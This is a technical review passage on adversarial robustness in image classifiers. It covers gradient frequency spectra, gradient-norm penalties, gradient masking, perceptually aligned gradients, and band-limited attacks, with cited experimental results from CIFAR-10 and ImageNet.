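Training on images with Gaussian noise has exactly this effect on a linear model. White noise adds the same variance λ to every frequency coefficient, so the factor v_k / (v_k + λ) is the fraction of the noisy coefficient's variance that comes from the image. If λ is 10, this fraction is about 0.91 for a coefficient of variance 100 and 0.09 for one of variance 1. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that both Gaussian noise and adversarial training bias networks towards low-frequency information.

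They also found that both kinds of training made CIFAR-10 networks somewhat more sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies. The simple model doesn't predict this, because every weight in the table shrinks. A linear model can reproduce it if its inputs are correlated, because one weight may then grow to replace another. The cause could be different in a deep network.

### How exact adversarial training differs from this penalty

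The penalty in the example is known as ridge regression. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compare it with adversarial training of the same linear model. For a linear model, the inner maximisation has an exact solution, and the loss for one example becomes

(|y − w · x| + ε‖w‖*)²,

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, which is the L2 norm for L2 attacks and the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks. Multiplying this out gives the ordinary squared error, the penalty ε²‖w‖*², and a cross term 2ε|y − w · x|‖w‖*. Because of the cross term, the penalty on the weights is stronger for examples that the model predicts badly.

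Ridge regression and L2 adversarial training can give very similar solutions when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, but Ribeiro and colleagues find that the methods differ when λ and ε are large or small. As λ grows, ridge weights approach zero without reaching it, whereas adversarial training sets every weight to exactly zero once ε passes a threshold. When the model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with any sufficiently small ε gives the solution that fits the data exactly with the smallest norm, so increasing ε within that range doesn't change the gradient's size or spectrum. Ridge regression approaches this minimum-norm solution only as λ goes to zero.

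For L-infinity attacks, the solution resembles that of the Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. These are pixel weights rather than Fourier coefficients, so the shrinkage formula above no longer applies. A weight pattern with a single nonzero pixel has equal power at every frequency, so L-infinity training of a linear model needn't produce a smooth gradient.

Deep networks trained with L-infinity budgets nevertheless tend to have smoother gradients. A result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues may help explain this. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, the average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost perfectly proportional, regardless of training method. If the norms rise and fall together in deep networks, penalizing either one should have similar effects. This explanation is incomplete because two gradients can have the same ratio of L1 to L2 norm but different spectra.

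For linear classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst attack subtracts ε‖w‖* from every example's margin (its score multiplied by its label of +1 or −1). This result is exact because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes between images, so the linear results are only a guide to how adversarial training affects deep networks.

### Gradient size and image resolution

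Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that untrained networks are already vulnerable, and more so for larger images. For a single unit connected to d pixel values, standard initialisation gives the weights a variance of 1/d, so that the output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. A typical weight then has magnitude 1/√d, and the sum of d such magnitudes is about √d. The change in the output that an L-infinity attack of fixed size can cause therefore grows as √d. The L2 norm of the weights stays constant, but an L2 budget that allows the same average change per pixel grows as √d, so the effect of an L2 attack grows at the same rate.

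They prove the same growth for deep networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The network's layout makes almost no difference. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 colour images would increase vulnerability by a factor of 7. The proof covers networks at initialisation and leaves out residual networks such as ResNet-50.

To test whether the claim holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy on clean images didn't depend on the size, but the L1 norm of the gradient and the vulnerability both grew with √d. Stronger PGD training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

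The theory concerns only gradient size, but this experiment also has implications for frequency. Suppose each pixel becomes a block of four copies. A network that used only the block's average would give each copy a quarter of the original gradient, leaving the L1 norm unchanged. In the theory, the four entries are uncorrelated and each is half as large as the original. Their sum, which measures the response to the original pixel, keeps the same typical size, but their absolute values add up to twice as much. The extra vulnerability comes from patterns that vary within a block, which are finer than anything in the enlarged images.

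In the linear model, such patterns have coefficients with zero variance. Ordinary training leaves their weights at their random initial values, but any positive penalty reduces them to zero. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who describe PGD training as acting as if it first shrank the images back to their original size.

Real high-resolution photographs contain useful fine detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PGD training on a 12-class subset of ImageNet balanced accuracy and robustness better with full-size 256 × 256 images than with shrunken copies, so robust training does more than discard high frequencies.

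*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the theory beyond first order. It studies convolutional networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. With high probability, the network's output is at most some constant a in absolute value, the gradient's L2 norm is at least some constant C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of the input. The gradient's norm is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that region, so following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The paper also proves that a single gradient step works. For most inputs, the length of that step relative to the image is of order 1/√d.

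They also show that a wide random convolutional layer scales patterns of any frequency by factors between two positive constants. Such a layer can't strongly favour high frequencies, yet networks built from these layers are vulnerable, which supports gradient size as the cause of vulnerability at initialisation. However, the proof uses layers that don't reduce resolution, so it leaves out the effects of downsampling in practical networks.

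### Robustness to changes that take an image away from the data

The account so far predicts smoother gradients, but the gradients of robust models also follow the objects in the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to off-manifold robustness. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixels. A small change along the surface gives another plausible image, while a change at right angles to it gives an image unlike any in the data.

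They prove that a network is less sensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. For very small noise of equal strength in all directions, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and the part due to off-manifold noise is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold component. Off-manifold noise therefore causes the same fraction of the expected squared change as the off-manifold component contributes to the gradient's squared length. This makes the theorem close to a restatement, and it doesn't explain why robust training would produce such gradients.

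In Srinivas and colleagues' explanation, a penalty on the gradient's squared length splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to fit, but reducing the off-manifold part does not. This is the zero-variance case of the linear model, except that the directions can differ from image to image. They say they have no rigorous proof of the explanation for deep networks.

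They also argue that the best possible classifier would ignore anything in the image that carries no information about the label, such as an unrelated background. As a check, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network showed the same pattern much more strongly.

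In the main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using gradient penalties, noise-based smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no regularisation, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, as the explanation predicts. At still higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

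These results don't show that the manifold explains more than frequency does. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, so the estimated surface probably leaves out many high-frequency directions that real images contain. The off-manifold noise would then have more high-frequency content than the on-manifold noise, and a network that was merely less sensitive to high frequencies could give the same result. A better test would compare on-manifold and off-manifold patterns with the same power spectrum.

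The two explanations make different predictions about edges. Moving an object by one pixel gives another plausible image, and the two images differ mainly at the object's outline, which contains high frequencies. The off-manifold account therefore allows sharp edges in a robust gradient, while uniform suppression of high frequencies would blur them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observe that robust ImageNet gradients generally concentrate on the edges in the image, which favours the off-manifold account.

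Srinivas and colleagues also measured how closely each gradient resembled the direction that would make the image more probable according to a diffusion model. On both CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet, the resemblance increased with the strength of robust training up to a point and then declined. Beyond the peak, the networks kept becoming less sensitive to small changes, but their gradients looked less like images and their accuracy fell.

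## Does training for smoother gradients make a network robust?

Training a network to have small input gradients makes it robust, and on ImageNet it becomes almost as robust as with adversarial training. There is much less evidence that low-frequency gradients are enough to make a network robust. The method that changes only the gradient's spectrum has no published accuracy under attack, and methods that make the gradient look more like an image probably change its size as well.

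### Gradient masking

Training on the gradient itself risks gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker but adversarial images still exist within the budget. If a two-class network's score for the correct class is ahead by m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is the gradient of m multiplied by −1/(1 + e^m). When m is 2, the multiplier is about −0.12. If we multiply both scores by 10, the gradient of m grows tenfold, but the multiplier shrinks to about −0.000000002, so the loss gradient becomes nearly six million times smaller. Every image keeps its original label, so the same perturbations still fool the network.

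Ross and Doshi-Velez tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened predictions of an earlier one. On two of their three datasets, the distilled network's loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The fast gradient sign method then returned the images unchanged, which made the network look robust, but perturbations generated using other networks still fooled it.

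Masking can also arise without vanishing gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network on single-step attacks, and at one point in training it had 52% accuracy against the single-step attack but less than 10% against 100-step PGD.

Several checks can expose gradient masking. Perturbations transferred from another network shouldn't work better than a direct attack, extra attack steps shouldn't keep lowering the accuracy, and a large enough perturbation budget should reduce the accuracy to zero. AutoAttack does part of this checking, because it combines gradient attacks on different losses with one attack that uses no gradients.

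### Penalising the size of the gradient

The oldest method adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the training objective:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ‖g‖₂² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace it to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as double backpropagation. One backward pass computes g. A second one runs back through that calculation to find how each weight affects the length of g, which requires second derivatives. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with a single-step attack nearly tripled it.

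They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. The penalised networks resisted perturbations computed on other networks, and generally did better than adversarially trained ones when the perturbations were large. But they "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the network's own gradient. Gradient masking usually has the opposite effect, making direct attacks look weak. The penalty therefore gave limited protection against an attacker with full access, even though the accuracy tests used only single-step attacks.

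Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label images that an attack had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, people agreed with the wrong answer for 16.4% of the images made to fool penalised networks and 2.0% of those made to fool standard ones. On SVHN, the figures were much closer, at 46.3% and 40.0%. Fooling a penalised digit classifier therefore seems to have required changes that people could recognise. Its gradients also looked smoother, but Ross and Doshi-Velez judged this by eye and made no quantitative claim.

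### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that a similar penalty can work on a large dataset. They used the L1 norm of the gradient, which determines the first-order gain from an L-infinity attack:

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225.

Dividing by σ converts the budget into the units of the preprocessed pixels. If both weights were 1, this loss would be the first-order approximation to the adversarial training loss. Training uses no attacked images.

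They started from a standard Swin-B transformer and trained it for 100 epochs. For comparison, they trained another copy on three-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, following a leading recipe for robust ImageNet networks. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at three L-infinity budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
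| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial (three-step PGD) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. A slightly stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues state in their abstract that the penalty takes 60% of the compute of adversarial training, but their timings give 63% (1.85 seconds per batch instead of 2.94). The penalty takes less compute because it needs five passes through the network per batch instead of eight.

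The result was similar for a small residual network on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalised network had 39.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 42.1%. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, with 78% compared to 70%.

Gradient masking probably does not explain the ImageNet result. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08 points. The penalised network kept 54% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack computed on it directly, and about 64% against one transferred from the adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

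### Why the activation function matters

Earlier attempts to use gradient penalties on large datasets had disappointing results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the activation function, the nonlinear step applied after each layer, was the cause. The slope of ReLU, a common activation function, jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. GELU and SiLU are similar functions whose slopes change smoothly. To test this, they took a trained ResNet-50, swapped its activation functions, fine-tuned it briefly so that it could classify again, and then applied each kind of robust training with the same recipe. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

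| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU adds 23 points to robust accuracy with the gradient penalty, but only 1 point with adversarial training. The input gradient depends partly on which units are switched on. ReLU's slope jumps at zero and is constant on either side, so the slope's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. The second backward pass therefore doesn't account for how a small change in the weights might switch units on or off. A weight update can lower the penalty for the current pattern of active units, but that pattern then changes.

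The failure with ReLU is thus due to optimisation. It doesn't show that a ReLU network with small gradients would be vulnerable, and a weak result from a gradient penalty may be due more to the training than to the idea. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the penalty needed an optimiser with adaptive step sizes and a low initial learning rate.

### Did smaller gradients or smoother ones help?

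The ImageNet penalty has no term for spatial frequency or image structure, yet it produced gradients that look much like those of the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of each gradient entry's size with the logarithm of the image's edge strength at the same pixel, and found −0.44 for the standard network and +0.57 for both robust ones. Penalising size was evidently enough to make the gradient follow the edges, which fits the linear account in which a uniform penalty changes the spectrum as a side effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues didn't measure the spectrum, and nothing in the experiment suggests that smoothness added to the effect of size.

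The gradient's size on clean images doesn't fully explain robustness, however. Its L2 norm averaged 28.7 for the standard network and 0.31 for both robust ones, yet the two robust networks differ by 4.5 points in accuracy at 4/255. As an attack moved away from the clean image, the penalised network's gradient grew faster than the adversarially trained network's, and so did its curvature relative to its length. This is expected, because the penalty acts only at the training images, while adversarial training also covers points around them. It also fits the accuracy gap between the methods, which widens with the budget from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255.

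### Changing the spectrum and leaving the size free

To find out whether frequency content matters in its own right, we need a penalty that ignores size. Fourier-regularisation, from Krishnamachari and colleagues, is such a penalty. It uses their Fourier-sensitivity measure, the share P_k of the gradient's power in each frequency ring k. The low-frequency version minimises

L + λ · (sum of P_k over k > N/6),

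where N is the image's width in pixels. On CIFAR-10, this penalises every ring from the sixth outwards. The shares don't depend on the gradient's size, so the penalty doesn't directly reward a smaller gradient. Other versions favour middle frequencies, high frequencies or an even spread.

The method moved the gradient's power to the chosen frequencies, and the low-frequency version made networks much less dependent on fine detail. In the stronger CIFAR-10 filtering test described earlier, which removes everything above ring 5, the regularised ResNet-50 kept 78.3% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for the standard network and 67.5% for the adversarially trained one. The test favours the regularised network, because the penalty trained it to be less sensitive to exactly the rings that the filter removes. High accuracy still wasn't guaranteed, since the penalty concerns tiny changes to an image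 and the filter makes a large one.

However, the regularisation lowered accuracy on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.9% to 87.1%. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, the regularised network was almost as accurate as the standard network on unfiltered images, and removing all frequencies above ring 37 lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 for the standard network. A stronger penalty raised accuracy on images of the same classes with moderate defocus blur from 59.2% to 71.5%.

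None of these figures measures robustness to adversarial attack. Krishnamachari and colleagues ran PGD on the regularised networks, but only to compare perturbation spectra with Fourier-sensitivity, and they report no adversarial accuracy for these networks. PGD produced mid-frequency perturbations for networks regularised towards middle frequencies, for example, so the attack used the frequencies to which the network remained sensitive.

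The most direct test of the question, attacking the regularised networks and measuring their gradient norms, has not been done. First-order theory suggests that the penalty alone would give little protection, because an attacker's gain depends on the gradient's norm. The norm would fall if training cut the high-frequency part and left the rest unchanged, but the penalty would be equally satisfied if the low-frequency part grew. The test would show which of these happened.

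### Smoothing the first layer's filters

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, smoothed a network's filters instead of its gradient. They observed that adversarial training gives the first layer smoother filters, and asked whether smoothing those filters by hand would also make a network more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they added to each first-layer weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours, repeating the border values where a neighbour was missing. They didn't retrain the network.

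With ρ = 1, the standard network's accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. This gain in robustness is marginal, since 8.6% is still below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% accuracy under the same attack, and smoothing its filters lowered this to 33.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that smooth filters don't always make a network robust.

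Even the 8.6% may be an overestimate. Tripling the budget to 0.09 lowered accuracy only to 7.8%, although a larger budget should have brought it close to zero. Such a small drop is a warning sign of gradient masking. The results also cover only the single-step attack and PGD.

The experiment also changes the scale of the filters. With ρ = 1, the weights of a 3 × 3 filter add up to nine times their old total, so the filter responds nine times as strongly to a uniform patch of the image. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether smoothness improves robustness. A fairer test would rescale the smoothed filters and retrain the rest of the network.

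### Steering the gradient towards edges

A third approach trains the direction of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed a map of edge strength for each image and added a loss to increase the cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of a class score. They picked the class at random for each image, favouring classes with a higher predicted probability. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this loss does not penalise large gradients.

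The resulting Swin-B, trained only on clean images, had 76.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The second figure is about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain all of this robustness, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, but the detailed checks described earlier were done on the norm-penalised network, not this one.

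Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But training the direction of the score gradients can also shrink the loss gradient. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to the difference between the two score gradients. If both have length 1, the difference has length 1.41 when they are perpendicular, but only 0.45 when their cosine similarity is 0.9. The edge map is the same for every class, so the training pulls all the score gradients towards one direction, and their shared component cancels out of the loss gradient.

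One of their measurements fits this explanation. In the edge-trained network, the correlation with edge strength was +0.61 for the score gradient and +0.39 for the loss gradient. In the other networks the two correlations were almost equal, as one would expect if only the edge-trained network's score gradients shared a large edge pattern. The explanation remains untested because their comparison of gradient norms leaves out the edge-trained network.

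In another variant, the absolute value of the score gradient was aligned with the edges. Training converged, but the network wasn't robust. The gradient was large at the edges, as intended, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. Large values at the edges are evidently not enough for robustness. This may be because smoothness matters, or because score gradients with erratic signs don't cancel and so leave the loss gradient large.

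### Training for perceptually aligned gradients

Researchers call a gradient perceptually aligned if changing an image along it towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports such gradients in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. The link between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients is therefore not limited to adversarial training.

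Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained each class-score gradient to point the same way as a target pattern, again using cosine similarity and only clean images. Three of the four kinds of target were the difference between the current image and an example of the class: a single arbitrary photograph, the nearest of a limited set of photographs, or the average of all the class's training images. The fourth was the difference between a diffusion model's estimates with and without the class label.

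The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned, one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned, nearest photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
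| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every target gave substantial robustness to L2 attacks but considerably reduced clean accuracy. The choice of target mattered far more for a vision transformer, where the three simple targets gave only 14% to 15% accuracy under the L2 attack and the diffusion target gave 61%. Adversarial training gave 43%, but it worked poorly for transformers trained from scratch on such a small dataset. The diffusion target was also clearly the best on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. It benefited from a separately trained image generator, which the adversarially trained networks lacked. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the benefits on TinyImageNet were small.

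Masking doesn't look like the main explanation here either. Besides AutoAttack, Ganz and colleagues tried gradient-free disturbances, including blur and salt-and-pepper noise, and the diffusion-aligned network withstood most of them better than the L2-trained one. When they doubled the L-infinity budget to 16/255, the diffusion-aligned network's accuracy fell to 1.9%, as expected if masking isn't inflating its measured robustness.

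It is less clear which property of the gradient made the network robust. Ganz and colleagues say their loss acts on direction regardless of norm, but the cancellation described for edges applies here too. Each simple target is an example minus the current image, so the targets for different classes all contain the same negative copy of that image. If the score gradients matched their targets in norm as well as direction, this shared part would cancel in the loss gradient, leaving only differences between the examples.

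The targets are also likely to be smooth. Class averages and photographs are both mostly low-frequency. The diffusion target is proportional to the difference between two denoised versions of the image, and both versions should be fairly blurred at the medium noise levels used. Aligning a gradient with any of these targets would therefore reduce its high-frequency content, whether or not the target meant anything to a person.

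This is a serious possibility because one arbitrary picture of a dog worked about as well as the average of all the dogs, even though it is a poor guide to how an image should change to become more dog-like. Meaningful content may still help, since the diffusion target did better than both. When Ganz and colleagues strengthened the diffusion-based penalty, robustness rose and the gradients looked more aligned, but they judged alignment by eye, and the gradients could also have become smoother.

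Training networks on scrambled targets could distinguish between these explanations. Randomising the phases of a target's Fourier coefficients keeps its power spectrum but makes the picture unrecognisable. If networks trained on scrambled targets were as robust as those trained on the originals, the picture's content would be unnecessary. Measuring their loss-gradient norms would then show whether smoothness had helped by itself or only by making the gradient smaller.

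## Attacks and noise confined to frequency bands

If most of a gradient's energy lies in one range of frequencies, small perturbations in that range should do the most damage. Researchers test this with attacks and noise that contain only chosen frequencies. The prediction holds on CIFAR-10, where standard networks are most vulnerable to high frequencies and adversarially trained ones to low frequencies. On ImageNet, adversarial training hardly changes which frequencies do the most damage, but it reduces the damage from all of them.

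### Restricting an attack to a band

Maiya and colleagues' method, DCT-PGD, adds one operation to each step of a PGD attack. It applies the cosine transform to the gradient, sets every coefficient outside the chosen band to zero, and transforms the result back into pixels. With D for the transform and M for a mask of ones and zeros, the projected gradient is

g_band = D⁻¹(M · D(g)),

where the dot multiplies matching entries. Under an L2 budget the attack moves along g_band, and under an L-infinity budget it moves along the signs of g_band. The table applies one such step to the three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 0.5) from the first section, with a budget of 0.1.

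| Permitted pattern | Projected gradient | Rise in loss, L2 | Rise in loss, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.15 |
| Slow change | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
| Alternation | 0.75, −1.5, 0.75 | 0.184 | 0.35 |
| All three | 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.35 |

The L2 column follows the gradient's spectrum exactly, but the L-infinity column doesn't. Under L-infinity, the attack restricted to alternation is identical to the unrestricted one because both gradients have the signs (+, −, +). That sign pattern is partly outside the band, with 11% of its energy in the constant pattern. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this leakage but keep the sign step so that their method works with AutoAttack. Their L-infinity results therefore separate the frequencies less cleanly than an L2 attack would.

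### Standard and robust networks, one frequency at a time

Maiya and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks at each of 64 frequencies in turn, with L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks lowered accuracy most for the standard network, while low-frequency attacks did so for the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at all frequencies but left the frequencies in much the same order of effectiveness. They found the same trends with a version of AutoAttack restricted to 16 frequency ranges, although they had to lower the budget slightly for the standard CIFAR-10 network. They present all these results as plots, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

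The ordering agrees with the gradient maps of the same kinds of network. This isn't fully independent evidence, because the attacks follow the gradient. But accuracy over a whole perturbation budget also depends on how the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, and the first-order ranking evidently holds despite those changes. The improvement at every frequency on ImageNet also fits the argument that adversarial training shrinks the low-frequency part of the gradient as well as the high-frequency part.

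They then used band-limited attacks for adversarial training. Each network resisted attacks at the frequencies it had trained on. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of others, while training on low frequencies protected against fewer. *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (2023), the published version of the study, again reports that results depend on the dataset. On the accompanying poster, Maiya and colleagues single out middle frequencies as transferring well.

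Another experiment divided each training perturbation between a low-frequency step with weight λ and a high-frequency step with weight 1 − λ. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, raising λ increased robustness and lowered clean accuracy, although ImageNet robustness fell steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed. Maiya and colleagues attribute these drops to a very high λ leaving out frequencies that matter, which are the high ones on CIFAR-10 and part of the middle range on ImageNet. Which frequencies adversarial training can safely neglect therefore depends on the dataset.

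### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map measures a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency without using the gradient. Yin and colleagues take a single wave pattern of L2 length 1, multiply it by a fixed size v and a random sign, and add it to the test images, perturbing each colour channel independently. They record the error rate for every frequency and plot the results on a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre.

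An attacker limited to a frequency band chooses the position of the wave's crests separately for each image, whereas this test uses a fixed pattern and varies only its sign, at random. To first order, the sign is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The error rate still rises because raising the loss can make a correct answer wrong, while lowering it leaves a correct answer correct.

The waves are also large. Yin and colleagues gave them a length of 4 on CIFAR-10, which changes a typical pixel value by at least 18/255, more than twice the usual L-infinity budget. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and one trained with Gaussian noise did far better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the very lowest. The difference was clearer in a second test, which used broader noise of length 8. When the noise contained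 only a 3 × 3 block of the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either of the others. When the noise was high-frequency, it had a higher error rate than both.

Krishnamachari and colleagues made heat maps for networks whose gradient spectra they had already measured. The standard CIFAR-10 network made most errors under noise at middle to high frequencies, and the standard SVHN network under noise at low to middle frequencies, matching their Fourier-sensitivity curves. Networks regularised to prefer a particular range were most vulnerable to noise in that range. A gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, yet the spectra predicted the effects of waves this large, which is good evidence that they capture a real property of the network.

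However, a heat map's average can overstate a network's robustness to attack. Averaged over all single-wave corruptions of length 4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 31.5% for the standard network and 47.5% for the one regularised towards low frequencies. On SVHN, the figures were 77.4% and 91.0%. The CIFAR-10 penalty exempts only the five innermost rings, which contain about 9% of the coefficients. A network sensitive only to those frequencies would be little affected by most of the waves in the average, but an attacker can still target them.

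### The spectrum of an unrestricted attack

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that when L2 PGD is not restricted to a frequency band, the mixture of frequencies in its perturbations closely matches the network's Fourier-sensitivity. The first step from a clean image has to match, but later steps add gradients from nearby images, so the resemblance shows that these gradients have similar spectra too.

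Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for a standard CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over the frequency coefficients, while those for an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are. The even spread is compatible with the high-frequency peak in Krishnamachari and colleagues' curves, because those curves sum the coefficients in each frequency ring, and higher-frequency rings generally contain more coefficients.

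The match concerns the frequencies PGD uses when it isn't restricted to a band, though it might also succeed at others. A defence that removes high frequencies, for example by JPEG compression, blocks the usual perturbations against a standard CIFAR-10 network. But the heat map shows that this network also makes errors at lower frequencies, and Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who searched there would easily find adversarial images.

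### Low-frequency attacks on the 2017 competition defences

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran this kind of search against the four best defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition. Each defence altered the image before passing it to a group of classifiers. One used a trained denoiser, another random resizing and padding, a third a set of geometric transformations, and the fourth median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network and used NASNet, a standard network, for comparison.

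Their attack was PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. They masked the cosine transform of the perturbation itself before adding it to the image, so the sign step could not reintroduce the masked frequencies. They compared masks that kept equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen coefficients, to test whether low frequencies mattered or any smaller search space would work as well. The low-frequency mask always worked best.

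Against the adversarially trained network alone, the low-frequency restriction raised the success rates of a single-step attack at 16/255 and a ten-step attack at 32/255 aimed at a particular wrong class. It didn't help a ten-step attack at 16/255 for which any wrong class counted as success, because the unrestricted version already succeeded consistently. The restriction helped much more when perturbations computed on this network were applied to the four defences. The competition-winning denoiser gave no additional protection against these low-frequency perturbations. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

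Against NASNet, the low-frequency attack beat the other masks but did worse than the unrestricted attack. Krishnamachari and colleagues interpret this study as showing that low-frequency attacks can't easily fool standard ImageNet networks. That overstates the results, because the low-frequency attack worked about as well on NASNet as on the adversarially trained network. The "low-frequency" range was also broad. The mask that Sharma and colleagues used for most comparisons kept 128 of 299 frequencies along each axis, which reaches 43% of the way to the finest pattern and includes some of what Krishnamachari and colleagues call middle frequencies.

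The adversarially trained network may have been so weak at low frequencies because of how it was trained. It was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which takes many of its perturbations from other, fixed networks. If those perturbations contained little low-frequency energy, training would have done little to make the network robust there. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that training may rarely sample this region, but they also consider that low-frequency robustness may be intrinsically difficult.

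They found no comparable weakness on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often their attack fooled the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255 when it used the lowest-frequency n × n of the 32 × 32 coefficients.

| n | Share of coefficients | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 54.6% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

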